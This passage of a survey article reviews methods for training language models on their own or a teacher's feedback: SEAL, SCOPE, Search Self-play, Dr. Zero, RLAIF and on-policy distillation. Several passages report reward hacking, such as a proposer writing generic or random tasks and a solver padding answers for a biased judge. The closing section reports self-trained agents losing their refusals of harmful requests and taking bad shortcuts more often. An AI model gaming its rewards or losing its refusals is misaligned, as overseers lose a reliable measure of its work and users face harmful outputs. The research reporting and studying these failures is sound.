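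RLPT has the model predict a longer segment instead of one token. This requires more planning, but predictions are harder to check because a segment can have many acceptable wordings. A related method, DuPO, has the model reconstruct its input from its own output and uses the quality of the reconstruction as the reward.

All these rewards are attractive for their scale, since every document contains its own answers. He and colleagues argue that such rewards could grow with the supply of text, without human labelling. But they tested external rewards on the Countdown puzzle, not on text prediction, so their experiments don't test this claim. Predicting a passage is also a different skill from using its contents later.

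### Rewarding notes that improve the model

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then asked it questions about each passage without showing it the text. The original model answered 32.7% correctly, and training on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%.

Their method, SEAL, has the model turn the passage into study notes first. Each training step works as follows:

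1. The model reads a passage and lists several implications of it, which can include inferences and restatements.
2. A small fine-tuning run on this material produces an updated copy of the model.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The notes that led to the highest accuracy become training examples for the note-writing model.

The researchers ran two rounds, each with 50 passages and five sets of notes per passage. They also compared SEAL's notes with notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. The table gives percentage accuracy, first when the model learned one passage at a time and then when it learned 200 together.

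| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and notes from the untrained note-writer | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and notes from SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

With one passage, ordinary notes added 6.2 points, and SEAL's training to write better notes added another 7.3. With 200 passages, ordinary notes gave most of the benefit, and the training added 2.8 points. Restating a text therefore helped considerably even without a reward, and the reward contributed less in the more realistic 200-passage setting.

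In the SQuAD experiment, SEAL's reward came from the dataset's reference questions and answers, although He and colleagues describe SEAL as a method in which models write their own questions from unlabelled text and earn rewards for self-supervised performance. Zweiger and colleagues acknowledge that this reliance on reference questions and answers prevents them from training SEAL on unlabelled collections, and they suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in view. Once the model has learned to take notes, however, it can write them for a new passage without reference questions and answers.

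SEAL also has a problem with forgetting. The researchers gave the model a stream of passages, updated it after each one, and retested it on the earlier ones. Accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined as the updates accumulated, though it did not collapse. The reward tests only the current passage, so it does not penalize notes that overwrite older knowledge.

The reward is also slow to compute, whereas matching an answer against a key is almost instantaneous. Each set of notes requires a fine-tuning run and a test, which together take 30 to 45 seconds. Processing the 500 sets in the two rounds one after another would take between four and six hours.

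### Grading open-ended work against a hidden document

If the model wrote the questions, SEAL would no longer need an answer key, but it would still need a way to judge the answers. Earlier document-based systems such as SPICE were limited to short answers that a simple rule could match. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to tasks with many acceptable answers, such as summaries, plans and long explanations.

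SCOPE starts with three copies of one model. The proposer reads a Wikipedia document, searches for related material and writes a task. The judge, which is frozen, reads the source and writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The solver sees only the task and has to search Wikipedia for what it needs. If the document described a bridge collapse, the task might be to explain the causes, and the rubric might require the date and the name of the faulty part.

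The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the solver's main reward is the share it met. The proposer earns the most when this share averages one half:

difficulty reward = 1 − 2 × |average rubric score − 0.5|

A frozen copy of the starting model can't add information to a closed loop. Here, though, the judge reads a document that the solver hasn't seen, so its criteria can carry information from outside. Kwan and colleagues state the requirement formally:

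information(rubric; document | question) > 0

The document must determine something about the rubric that can't be inferred from the question alone. A rubric that any sensible answer would satisfy fails this condition.

The researchers trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared each with a version trained on about 9,000 curated prompts. The rubrics for those prompts came from much stronger models. Both versions used the same frozen judge during training. The table gives average scores on eight open-ended benchmarks and seven short-answer ones.

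| Model | Open-ended: start | SCOPE | Curated prompts | Short answers: start | SCOPE | Curated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 45.9 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 | 54.0 | 61.8 | 60.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 40.0 | 49.2 | 48.6 |

In this setting, a supply of documents helped about as much as a set of questions collected by people. SCOPE also improved creative writing in all three models, whereas the curated prompts made it worse in two. This is surprising for a method built on encyclopaedia articles, and suggests that the solver learned more than how to look up facts.

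Part of each gain came from learning the format for repeated searches, which Kwan and colleagues say the model learned in the first of three rounds. To exclude this effect, they compared Qwen3-8B after the first and third rounds. They replayed its answers, swapping only the searches or only the final writing.

| Benchmark | Gain from better searches | Gain from better writing |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (facts from several articles) | +3.6 | +0.9 |
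| Natural Questions (mostly one fact) | +0.6 | +2.7 |
| ResearchQA (long scholarly answers) | +2.2 | +3.5 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | +0.4 | +1.3 |

The two gains add up to nearly all the improvement between those rounds. So the model got better at both finding and using material, and finding it mattered more when the answer required several articles.

The frozen judge's size mattered more for writing rubrics than for grading. Changing the grader's size from 4 to 32 billion parameters moved the average by only 0.7 points. Using a 4-billion-parameter rubric writer instead of the 8-billion one lowered the average by 2.8 points, and its rubrics often left out the dates, amounts and names in the source, so almost any response on the right topic could pass. Increasing the rubric writer to 32 billion parameters added only 0.5 points. These results suggest that a judge's careful reading of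 the source matters more than sophisticated grading.

The loop was still easy to exploit. Without checks that each task concerned its source and named identifiable things, the proposer wrote increasingly generic tasks, and Qwen3-8B finished at 37.4, slightly below its starting score. Without a penalty for long answers, the solver padded its responses because the judge scored longer ones higher, and the model's score fell to 32.8. Both versions had scored about as well as the full method through the second round, so a shorter experiment would have missed these failures.

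SCOPE also needed a proposer that kept learning. When the researchers froze it after the first round, the solver gained 0.8 points over the next two rounds instead of 3.4. The old tasks had become too easy, with an average rubric score of 0.71.

### Checking a question with the documents behind it

SCOPE combines assigned documents with search. A model relies more on retrieval when it has to find the material for its own questions. Self-RAG (2023) used retrieval only to write and check answers, while *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) also used it to create the tasks.

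Their proposer receives an answer and works backwards to a question. In one example, the answer is Castle Drogo. The proposer searches for it and learns that Edwin Lutyens was the architect, then searches again and learns that he laid out the garden at Hestercombe House with Gertrude Jekyll. It then asks for the 20th-century castle in Devon by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver has to retrace the connection by searching.

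The proposer gets a higher reward the more often the solver fails, so its easiest strategy would be to write impossible questions. To prevent this, a checker tries to answer each question from the documents the proposer found, without searching. If it can't produce the original answer, the question isn't used for training. This task filter relies on evidence being harder to find than to read.

The first version let some ambiguous questions pass the check. If the proposer had read five biographies, it could ask "Who was born earliest?" The checker would compare the five people and answer correctly, but a solver with access to all of Wikipedia couldn't know which five the question meant. Lu and colleagues therefore added unrelated documents to the checker's reading. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average scores on three general benchmarks and on four that require combining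 facts.

| Version | General questions | Questions combining facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No document check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check with no unrelated documents | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with four unrelated documents | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven unrelated documents | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training achieved almost nothing. The documents helped because they gave the loop a way to discard bad questions, not just because they supplied topics. The best number of unrelated documents is less certain, since the scores for combined facts vary irregularly and the researchers chose four using these same benchmarks.

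Across all seven benchmarks, the full method raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 41.5 to 49.5 and Qwen3-8B from 52.5 to 56.3. The pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.3 to 48.7, though a model with no instruction tuning can improve a lot just by learning to follow the search procedure. Search-R1, a search agent of similar size that had trained on human questions and answers, started at 53.9 and rose to 55.7 with self-play. Human data thus still gave an advantage in this evaluation, but self-play also helped a model already trained on it.

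The proposer and solver also had to learn together. Training only the solver gave an average score of 44.2, and training only the proposer gave 41.7. With a fixed proposer, the solver soon answered nearly 90% of its practice questions, while its scores on two held-out benchmarks rose and then fell.

A small change to the proposer's reward caused a worse failure. When the researchers deducted 0.1 for each invalid question, the proposer wrote more random questions and even fewer were valid, until there were almost no new valid ones. The solver's reward kept rising because the solver was training on old questions.

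Lu and colleagues describe the method as free of supervision, but an appendix lists two substantial outside inputs. One is a set of 50,000 answers sampled from the training sets of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and a third public dataset. The other is a separate model that checks the questions. In the main description the solver does this itself, but by default the experiments used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is more than four times the size of the 7-billion-parameter learners. The same model graded the benchmark answers.

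The answer list probably matters less than its size suggests, because an answer without its question carries little information. In another example, the proposer receives only the name "George Smith". The search engine returns a politician, a historian and an artist, and the proposer chooses the politician. Everything except the name comes from Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also improved by similar amounts on the two benchmarks whose training answers appear in the list (8.7 points on average) and on the other five (7.7).

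The larger checker is harder to dismiss. The most useful missing test would be to have the 7-billion-parameter model act as its own checker, since so much depended on the check. Without that test, the results show only what retrieval can do with a stronger model's help.

### Questions without a list of answers

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) removes both the answer list and the separate checker. Its proposer starts from a document, picks something mentioned in it, and follows a chain of searches to a related fact. It then writes a question that leads from the starting item to that fact. The proposer therefore supplies the answer as well as the question, and a solver earns a reward only if it gives exactly that answer.

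The proposer's reward depends on how many of the solver's n attempts are correct. If k attempts succeed:

difficulty reward = (n − k) ÷ (n − 1), when k is between 1 and n − 1

The reward is zero if all attempts fail or all succeed. With five attempts, a question that the solver gets right once receives a reward of 1, and one that it gets right four times receives 0.25. Requiring at least one success removes many faulty questions, but it is a weaker safeguard than the document check. If the answer key is wrong and the solver makes the same mistake in just one attempt, the question receives the maximum reward. Yue and colleagues accept that some incorrect or ambiguous answers remain.

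They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and compared them with systems that used human questions and answers. The table shows exact-match percentages averaged over the seven benchmarks used in the *Search Self-play* experiments.

| System | Human questions and answers in training | Search | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval without further training | No | Yes | 27.0 | 30.4 |
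| R1-Instruct | Yes | No | 22.4 | 27.1 |
| Search-R1 | Yes | Yes | 32.7 | 38.4 |
| Dr. Zero | No | Yes | 32.6 | 37.2 |

Dr. Zero almost matches Search-R1, which is strong evidence that a search agent doesn't need human training questions, at least for short factual answers. But access to the documents explains much of the score. An untrained model with retrieval beat one trained on human answers without search, and Dr. Zero's training added 5.6 points over plain retrieval for the smaller model and 6.8 for the larger.

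These percentages are not comparable with those of Lu and colleagues, who used a language model to check whether each answer was equivalent to the correct one. A 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 averages 53.9 in their evaluation and 38.4 under exact matching.

The gains also levelled off quickly. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 30.4%, 31.9% and 32.6% after its three rounds, and the larger one scored 36.6%, 37.2% and 36.0%. The main comparison uses each model's best round (the third for the small model and the second for the larger one), but someone without labelled benchmarks would not have known when to stop.

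Yue and colleagues did not train a version of Dr. Zero without search. The closest comparison is between R1-Instruct and Search-R1, which scored about 10 to 11 points higher. But R1-Instruct lacked search during both training and testing, so the gap does not separate the effect of search in training from its effect at test time.

A more specific experiment removed the proposer's starting document but kept the search engine. After one round, the small model's average was 24.5% instead of 30.4%, which was lower than with plain retrieval. About four-fifths of the loss came from the three benchmarks with simpler questions. On the four that require several facts, the average fell from 20.7% to 18.6%. Without a starting document, the proposer has to choose topics from what the model already knows, because a search engine only returns results for the queries it is given. Yue and colleagues conclude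 that the starting documents made the proposer's questions more diverse.

*SearchMaster* (2026), a later system, criticizes Dr. Zero for judging difficulty by the solver's success rate, which measures whether answers were right but not whether finding them took any real searching. A question about an obscure detail can be hard even if a single lookup would answer it. *SearchMaster* also objects that the predefined answers in *Search Self-play* restrict what the proposer can explore.

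### Self-feedback on search results

Both of these search systems update a model's weights according to whether it reached a particular answer. A simpler approach is to have a model criticise its own searches and answers and then try again. Ateia and Kruschwitz (2025), in *Can Language Models Critique Themselves?*, tested this at BioASQ, an annual competition in which systems search the biomedical literature and answer questions written by experts. They changed only the prompts, so their study tests just one part of a self-improvement loop, namely whether a model's critiques of its own work are useful when it has documents to consult.

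For retrieval, each model wrote a query, looked at the top ten results, criticised the query and revised it. The competition scored the ranking of relevant documents by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. Ateia and Kruschwitz compared eight pairs of runs, with and without feedback, over four batches of questions. Feedback lowered the score in six pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, for example, fell from 0.253 to 0.206 in the first batch. The largest change was an increase, from 0.185 to 0.260, for o3-mini in the second batch.

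Ten examples of successful queries were evidently more useful than the model's own criticism. In the first two batches, the run that gave Gemini 2.0 Flash these examples ranked documents better than any of the team's other runs.

Feedback on answers had mixed effects. It sometimes helped o4-mini with yes-or-no questions when the organisers supplied relevant passages. In a small preliminary test, GPT-4o-mini's score on such questions fell from 0.911 to 0.833, whether it reviewed its own answers or received feedback from a stronger model.

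These are preliminary scores for models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may criticise their work more reliably. The checker in *Search Self-play* only tests whether the documents lead to one particular answer, and the loop discards the question if they don't. The BioASQ models, by contrast, had no target answer to compare with, and they revised their work whether or not the criticism was right.

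### New facts, costs and errors in the source

SEAL stores facts from a fixed text in the model's weights, where the model can use them without looking anything up. But after studying 200 passages, the model still missed more than half of the questions, and each update risked overwriting what it had learned from earlier ones. Search agents leave the facts in the document collection, so an update to the collection takes effect at once and overwrites nothing in the model.

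The models in the search systems were also tested with search switched on, so their scores don't measure how many facts training added to the weights. Experiments with SCOPE suggest that much of what the model learned was how to search and write from sources. This is an improvement, but a model trained this way may gain little on questions it has to answer from memory.

It is also uncertain how many of the facts were new to the models. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models had already stored almost all the Wikipedia facts in their test but often failed to recall them. The models in this section are much smaller and have probably stored less, but for some questions a retrieved passage may only have helped the model recall a fact it had learned in pretraining.

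The methods also differ in which answers they can check. For text prediction, a program can compare the answer with the original words. Dr. Zero needs questions with one short answer. SCOPE can check essays, but only by using a judge that is biased toward long responses. As tasks become more open, the reward depends less on the document and more on the judge's interpretation.

Search slows training because the model has to stop and read during every attempt. The standard way to train a proposer is to test four candidate questions with four attempts each, which requires 20 runs for each starting document. Yue and colleagues reduced this to six by having the proposer write one question and comparing it with others that needed the same number of steps. Training the small model's proposer for one round then took 33 GPU-hours instead of 85, and the final average was about the same (32.6% against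 32.0%). In *Search Self-play*, comparing several proposed questions for each answer raised the average from 49.5 to 50.9 but made each training step six times slower.

None of these rewards tests whether the source is true. If an article gives the wrong year for a treaty, a model earns its reward by repeating that year. The document check in *Search Self-play* would approve the question, because the article supports the answer. A solver might find the right year by searching for a second article, but the reward would penalise it for giving that year.

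Errors in source text are less dangerous than errors in a majority vote in one respect. The vote depends on the model, so training on a wrong majority answer makes the model more likely to vote for it again. Training on an article that gives the wrong year doesn't change the article, and other articles can contradict it. People can also correct the article and retrain the model, but there may be no such record to correct when a model has trained on its own errors.

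### How raw the text is

"Unlabelled" means that nobody has attached questions or grades to a text, but people or models may still have selected and cleaned it. In instruction backtranslation, people wrote the extraction rules and a model filtered the pairs. Results were poor without that filter, which is the clearest evidence here that ordinary web text doesn't work without processing.

The newer systems mostly avoid the problem by using Wikipedia. SCOPE and Dr. Zero take their documents from the English edition, and *Search Self-play* searches a 2018 copy. SEAL's passages come from SQuAD, whose creators selected them from Wikipedia articles. Volunteers have already removed much of the spam, repetition and nonsense from this text and organised it by subject. A system that starts from a random article gets a well-defined topic and facts that somebody thought worth recording.

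Other models also affect the learner's input. In both *Search Self-play* and Dr. Zero, a separate trained model, E5, ranks the passages for each query, and the learner receives only the top three. In *Search Self-play*, the 32-billion-parameter checker then filters the training questions. SCOPE's filter is less external because its judge is a copy of the learner.

Natural Questions, HotpotQA and several of the other short-answer benchmarks were also built from Wikipedia, so a model practises on the same encyclopaedia that contains the test answers. The comparison with systems trained on human questions is still fair, because they search Wikipedia too. But the overlap makes the results a poor guide to performance on a company's internal files or on web pages that contradict one another. SCOPE's gains in creative writing and health advice are better evidence of wider benefits, although they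 were smaller than its gains on research tasks.

More processing can also make web text suitable. Nemotron-CrossThink, as He and colleagues describe it, collects questions and answers from the web in subjects such as law and physics and converts them to multiple choice so that a program can check them. They count this as a reward from unlabelled text. But if a web page already contains a question and its answer, a person has labelled the data, even if they never intended it for training.

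## Feedback from a stronger model

In *Search Self-play*, a 32-billion-parameter model filtered the questions that a smaller model practised on. A stronger model can also write finished answers, pick the better of two answers, correct the smaller model's output token by token, or write new tasks. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model in training the student.

### What each kind of help carries

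| The teacher supplies | What training does with it | How much it carries |
|---|---|---|
| A finished answer | Makes each of the teacher's tokens more likely | Something at every token, but only for situations the teacher gets into |
| A preference between two answers | Favours the better answer over the worse one | At most one bit per pair |
| Token-by-token correction | Rewards or penalises each token the student wrote | Something at every token, in the student's own situations |
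| A new task | Gives the student something to attempt | Nothing about the right answer unless the teacher adds one |

Training a student model on a teacher's finished answers is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Every token that the student found unlikely acts as a correction, so a long answer can teach a lot. But if the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, nothing in its training covers what to do next. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice has to play.

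A preference can apply to answers the student wrote itself, but it carries very little information. Even a complete ranking of eight answers carries at most 15.3 bits, however long the answers are, because eight items have only 40,320 possible orders. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression. A preference reduces a judgement to a single number and leaves out the reasons that a written critique would keep.

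On-policy distillation corrects the student's own answers in detail. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it once and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point:

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability ÷ student's probability)

Suppose the student has a 50% chance of writing "multiply" and the teacher has a 5% chance. With natural logarithms, the reward is about −2.3. If the student's chance is 60% and the teacher's is 90%, the reward is about +0.4. Averaged over everything the student might write, the reward equals minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so training makes the student behave more like the teacher.

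In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small Qwen3 model answers a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. It does the arithmetic correctly but doesn't account for the ice melting. The teacher, a much larger Qwen3 model, penalises the tokens that begin the misleading steps but not the wrong final answer, which follows predictably from those steps. Grading against an answer key would have shown only that the final answer was wrong.

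A stronger model's token-by-token corrections provide more information as the student's answer gets longer, whereas a single right-or-wrong verdict provides the same amount at any length. The student doesn't necessarily learn in proportion to the answer's length, because the two models agree on many tokens, and those tokens provide almost no information.

A stronger model can also supply new tasks, as the teacher does in LLM2LLM. SPICE also tests a stronger question-writer. A well-chosen task lets the student practice on a weakness, but the student still needs some other signal to learn which answers are right.

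### Does the judge have to be stronger?

Training on a model's preferences began with *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to written principles, and later learned from a mixture of human and model-generated preferences. Like Dromedary's 16 principles, these were a small outside input. The final model beat one trained by supervised fine-tuning, but the experiments didn't directly compare AI feedback with human feedback.

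*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and in RLAIF the feedback comes from a model instead. In the main experiments, PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, compared pairs of answers in both orders, because models tend to favour an answer for its position. A reward model trained on these preferences then scored the answers of a much smaller student, PaLM 2 XS. The table shows how often, in per cent, human evaluators preferred the trained student to its starting version.

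| Source of the feedback | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 64 |
| Larger model | 71 | 63 |
| Model of the student's size | 68 | Not tested |
| Model of the student's size, scoring answers directly | 74 | 66 |

Feedback from the larger model worked about as well as feedback from people. It worked better on a third task, harmless dialogue, where evaluators judged 88% of the answers harmless, compared with 76% with human feedback and 64% before training. Lee and colleagues estimate that labelling by the model cost less than a tenth as much as labelling by people.

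In the third row, a judge of the student's size replaced the large one. The preference rate fell from 71% to 68%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the last row, the small judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. For helpful dialogue, this judge was the same model the student started from. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require a stronger model.

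This is surprising because the small judge made much worse labels, agreeing with human preferences on 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one. One plausible explanation is that a reward model averages over thousands of labels, so random errors partly cancel, though shared biases would not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a biased or overconfident judge can distort what the student learns to aim for.

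Better labels still have some value. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues trained two students that differed only in how well their labels matched human preferences, and the student with the better labels won significantly more often. The small judge had also been instruction-tuned, so it had already been trained on human input. And people can prefer one summary to another without agreeing on a single correct answer, so a judge that can pick the clearer of two summaries may be useless for picking the correct one of two proofs.

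### Token-by-token correction: costs and scores

Alibaba's Qwen team compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation from similar starting points. Thinking Machines reproduces the figures, which cover the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's finished answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
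| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

The distilled model scored higher at a tenth of the cost. These figures exclude the cost of creating the teacher, so they apply only to someone who already has one.

Thinking Machines then ran its own version of on-policy distillation, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after training on 400,000 finished answers. About 150 steps of distillation raised the score to 70%. Extrapolating from a trend suggests that reaching 70% with more finished answers would have taken about two million of them. By this rough estimate, distillation takes a ninth of the compute if those answers already exist and about a thirtieth if the teacher must write them.

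In a cleaner experiment with a single model, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched its teacher in under 10 steps. The researchers argue that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while distillation copies a strategy already found.

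The questions mattered little. When the researchers trained the copy on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem, it still roughly matched its teacher on AIME. A teacher's corrections can evidently replace much of what a model would otherwise learn from a large collection of questions.

Sending the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token requires extra memory and communication. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) notes that recent open models are instead trained using only the teacher's probability for the token the student chose. This gives a noisier estimate of the same quantity.

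*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that in long answers, the teacher's corrections became less reliable the further into the answer they came, and that instability began in the late tokens and spread backwards. In a related method, a model corrects itself after reading the solution, without a separate teacher. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that this method made five models worse on long reasoning traces, even though all five had been built to reason at length.

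### One teacher answer as an anchor

If a teacher is called to judge every attempt, 10,000 questions with eight attempts each require 80,000 calls. Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce this to 10,000 in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* by asking the teacher for only one answer per question. They designed the method for organisations that run small models on their own hardware.

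The student first learns from a set of finished teacher answers. In the second stage, it writes several attempts at each question and scores them with the teacher's answer in view. It also scores the teacher's answer, which serves as the anchor:

margin = score of the attempt − score of the anchor

Attempts with higher margins get more weight, and training makes the student more likely to produce them. An attempt that falls short of the anchor still gets some weight, since it may be a good answer of a different kind.

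Kou and colleagues prove that the weights preserve the student's ranking of its attempts, but not that the ranking is right, which depends on how well the student can use the anchor. The table shows how often a judge model preferred Qwen2.5-7B's answers to those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in percentages adjusted for length.

| Task | First stage only | More teacher answers to imitate | Self-scoring without an anchor | Anchor |
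|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, first set | 45.2 | 33.7 | 39.2 | 55.3 |
| Writing, second set | 48.7 | 38.7 | 51.8 | 54.3 |
| Counting and probability | 48.7 | 53.3 | 49.2 | 57.3 |
| Geometry | 58.3 | 65.8 | 62.3 | 70.9 |

The anchor version did best on all four tasks. Further imitation hurt writing and helped mathematics, although Kou and colleagues report that it generally makes the student worse. A teacher's answer seems to be a better example to imitate for a proof or calculation than for a story, which can succeed in many ways.

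The gap between the last two columns overstates the anchor's effect, because the version without an anchor also used a different training algorithm and made only one attempt per question, so it couldn't compare attempts. No test removed the anchor while keeping the rest of the method the same. The absolute numbers also need careful interpretation, because the judge picked the answer it rated higher and did not check it against a key.

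### Is the teacher a ceiling?

A common objection to all these methods is that a student can't surpass its teacher. For pure imitation, this is almost true by definition. The token reward is highest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so perfect training would produce a copy of the teacher.

The objection is weaker for judges. In the helpful-dialogue experiment, the judge was the student's own starting version, and evaluators preferred the trained student to that version 66% of the time. The judge could recognise better answers than it usually wrote, an example of the generation-verification gap. Similarly, SEAL learned slightly more from its own notes than from those of the much stronger GPT-4.1.

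Even distillation can go past the teacher with a small change to the reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, compare the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before training, and push the student further in the direction in which the teacher has moved:

log(student) = log(teacher) + (λ − 1) × [log(teacher) − log(reference)]

This formula gives the student's ideal probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to 1. At λ = 1, the student copies the teacher. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the reference gives the first answer 40% of the time while the teacher gives it 60% of the time. With λ = 1.25, the student gives it about 65% of the time. The formula raises the first answer's probability even if that answer is wrong, so using it assumes that the teacher's change from the reference is an improvement.

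The teachers in the main experiment were copies of the student, each of which had been trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics or code. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and three coding benchmarks.

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for that subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student after ordinary distillation | 46.5 | 60.8 |
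| Student with λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |

Ordinary distillation roughly matched the teachers, consistent with the objection, and the extended version beat both. Another 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the mathematics teacher's score only to 46.9, so the teacher having stopped too early doesn't fully explain the student's advantage. Training could become unstable at λ = 1.5, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the student exploiting tokens with exaggerated rewards.

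These teachers had learned from answer keys and unit tests. The students improved slightly on what the teachers had learned, but the original 30-point gain in mathematics came from those external checks.

Students stayed well below a much larger teacher, a 30-billion-parameter model that scored 59.7 on the same mathematics tests. With λ = 1.25, a 4-billion-parameter student rose from 15.4 to 45.3 and a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 8.8 to 25.4. Imitating finished answers had raised their scores only to 35.1 and 13.5. The smaller student gained much less from the same teacher, so its own capacity probably limited it more than the teacher did.

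A teacher's higher score doesn't guarantee that it will help the student. Li and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and trained it to match its own earlier version, which erased all its gains. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, the student fell to about the same level. The larger teacher had never had that reinforcement learning, and matching it token by token returned the student to its old way of reasoning.

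They conclude that a good teacher needs to reason in a style close to the student's and have some ability that the student's own training didn't provide. A 7-billion-parameter teacher that had gone through further reinforcement learning helped a small student much more than one from the same stage of training as the student. When styles differ too much, starting with some finished teacher answers can bring them closer. These conclusions are consistent with Alemohammad and colleagues' finding that a small Qwen2.5 model learned more from its own text than from a larger model's.

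*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) extends this idea by using the difference between a teacher before and after reinforcement learning as the signal. The student can then learn from what the teacher gained, even if the teacher is weaker overall. The direction of a teacher's improvement may therefore be more useful than its score.

### Safety during self-training

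A reward for correct code or mathematics doesn't train a model to keep refusing harmful requests. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested the safety of models trained by Absolute Zero, which practises on its own coding tasks, and by another system that generates its own environments and tasks. All the models became less safe on the benchmarks used. When the researchers ran Absolute Zero for 200 steps and tested the model every 10 steps, its safety declined gradually.

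After self-training, an agent trained to operate a computer no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided phishing sites. Safety can also decline without any change to a model's weights. A coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. After three rounds of saving strategies from ordinary programming work and reading them back, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

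*ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the teacher-answer anchor, tried to limit such losses by adding an outside supervisor, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to Absolute Zero and to R-Zero. The supervisor reviews the tasks, plans, reasoning and outputs, and also receives the number of answers that passed the loop's own check. It points out risks and errors without giving solutions. A summary of its comments is added to the student's instructions for the next step, but the loop's rewards don't change.

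As a control, Shi and colleagues also ran each loop with a fixed set of safety instructions and no supervisor. The table shows the average failure rate (%) on three safety benchmarks.

| Model and loop | Before self-training | Loop alone | Fixed instructions | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder-3B, Absolute Zero | 15.6 | 24.1 | 23.5 | 22.5 |
| 7B, Absolute Zero | 20.9 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 |
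| Coder-7B, Absolute Zero | 18.2 | 21.1 | 19.7 | 16.2 |
| Coder-14B, Absolute Zero | 13.7 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 13.9 |
| 4B, R-Zero | 20.1 | 16.0 | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| 8B, R-Zero | 19.2 | 12.8 | 11.2 | 7.9 |

The loop with the supervisor gave the best result of the three every time. The loop alone made only three of the six models less safe on this measure, whereas Shao and colleagues found that every model became less safe. The two teams used partly different tests and starting models, so safety loss seems to depend on both.

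R-Zero also made the 8-billion-parameter model worse at resisting bad shortcuts. In 41 test cases, the model saw records of past work in which a bad shortcut, such as giving refunds nobody had asked for, had earned high ratings. It resisted the shortcut in 61.0% of cases before self-training and 34.1% after R-Zero. It resisted in 73.2% with the supervisor and 43.9% with fixed instructions. This is the paper's strongest evidence that continuing supervision adds something a good prompt doesn't.

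The supervisor barely restored performance on SALAD-Bench, one of the three benchmarks in the average. Coder-3B's error rate there was 23.0% before self-training, 47.1% after Absolute Zero and 46.3% with the supervisor. The 7B model's error rate went from 19.3% to 30.5% and then 30.1%. Only Coder-14B, which had lost 3 points, recovered most of its loss. The 7B model's resistance to shortcuts also stayed below its starting level, at 46.3% compared with 56.1%. Mathematics and coding averages changed by less than 2 points.

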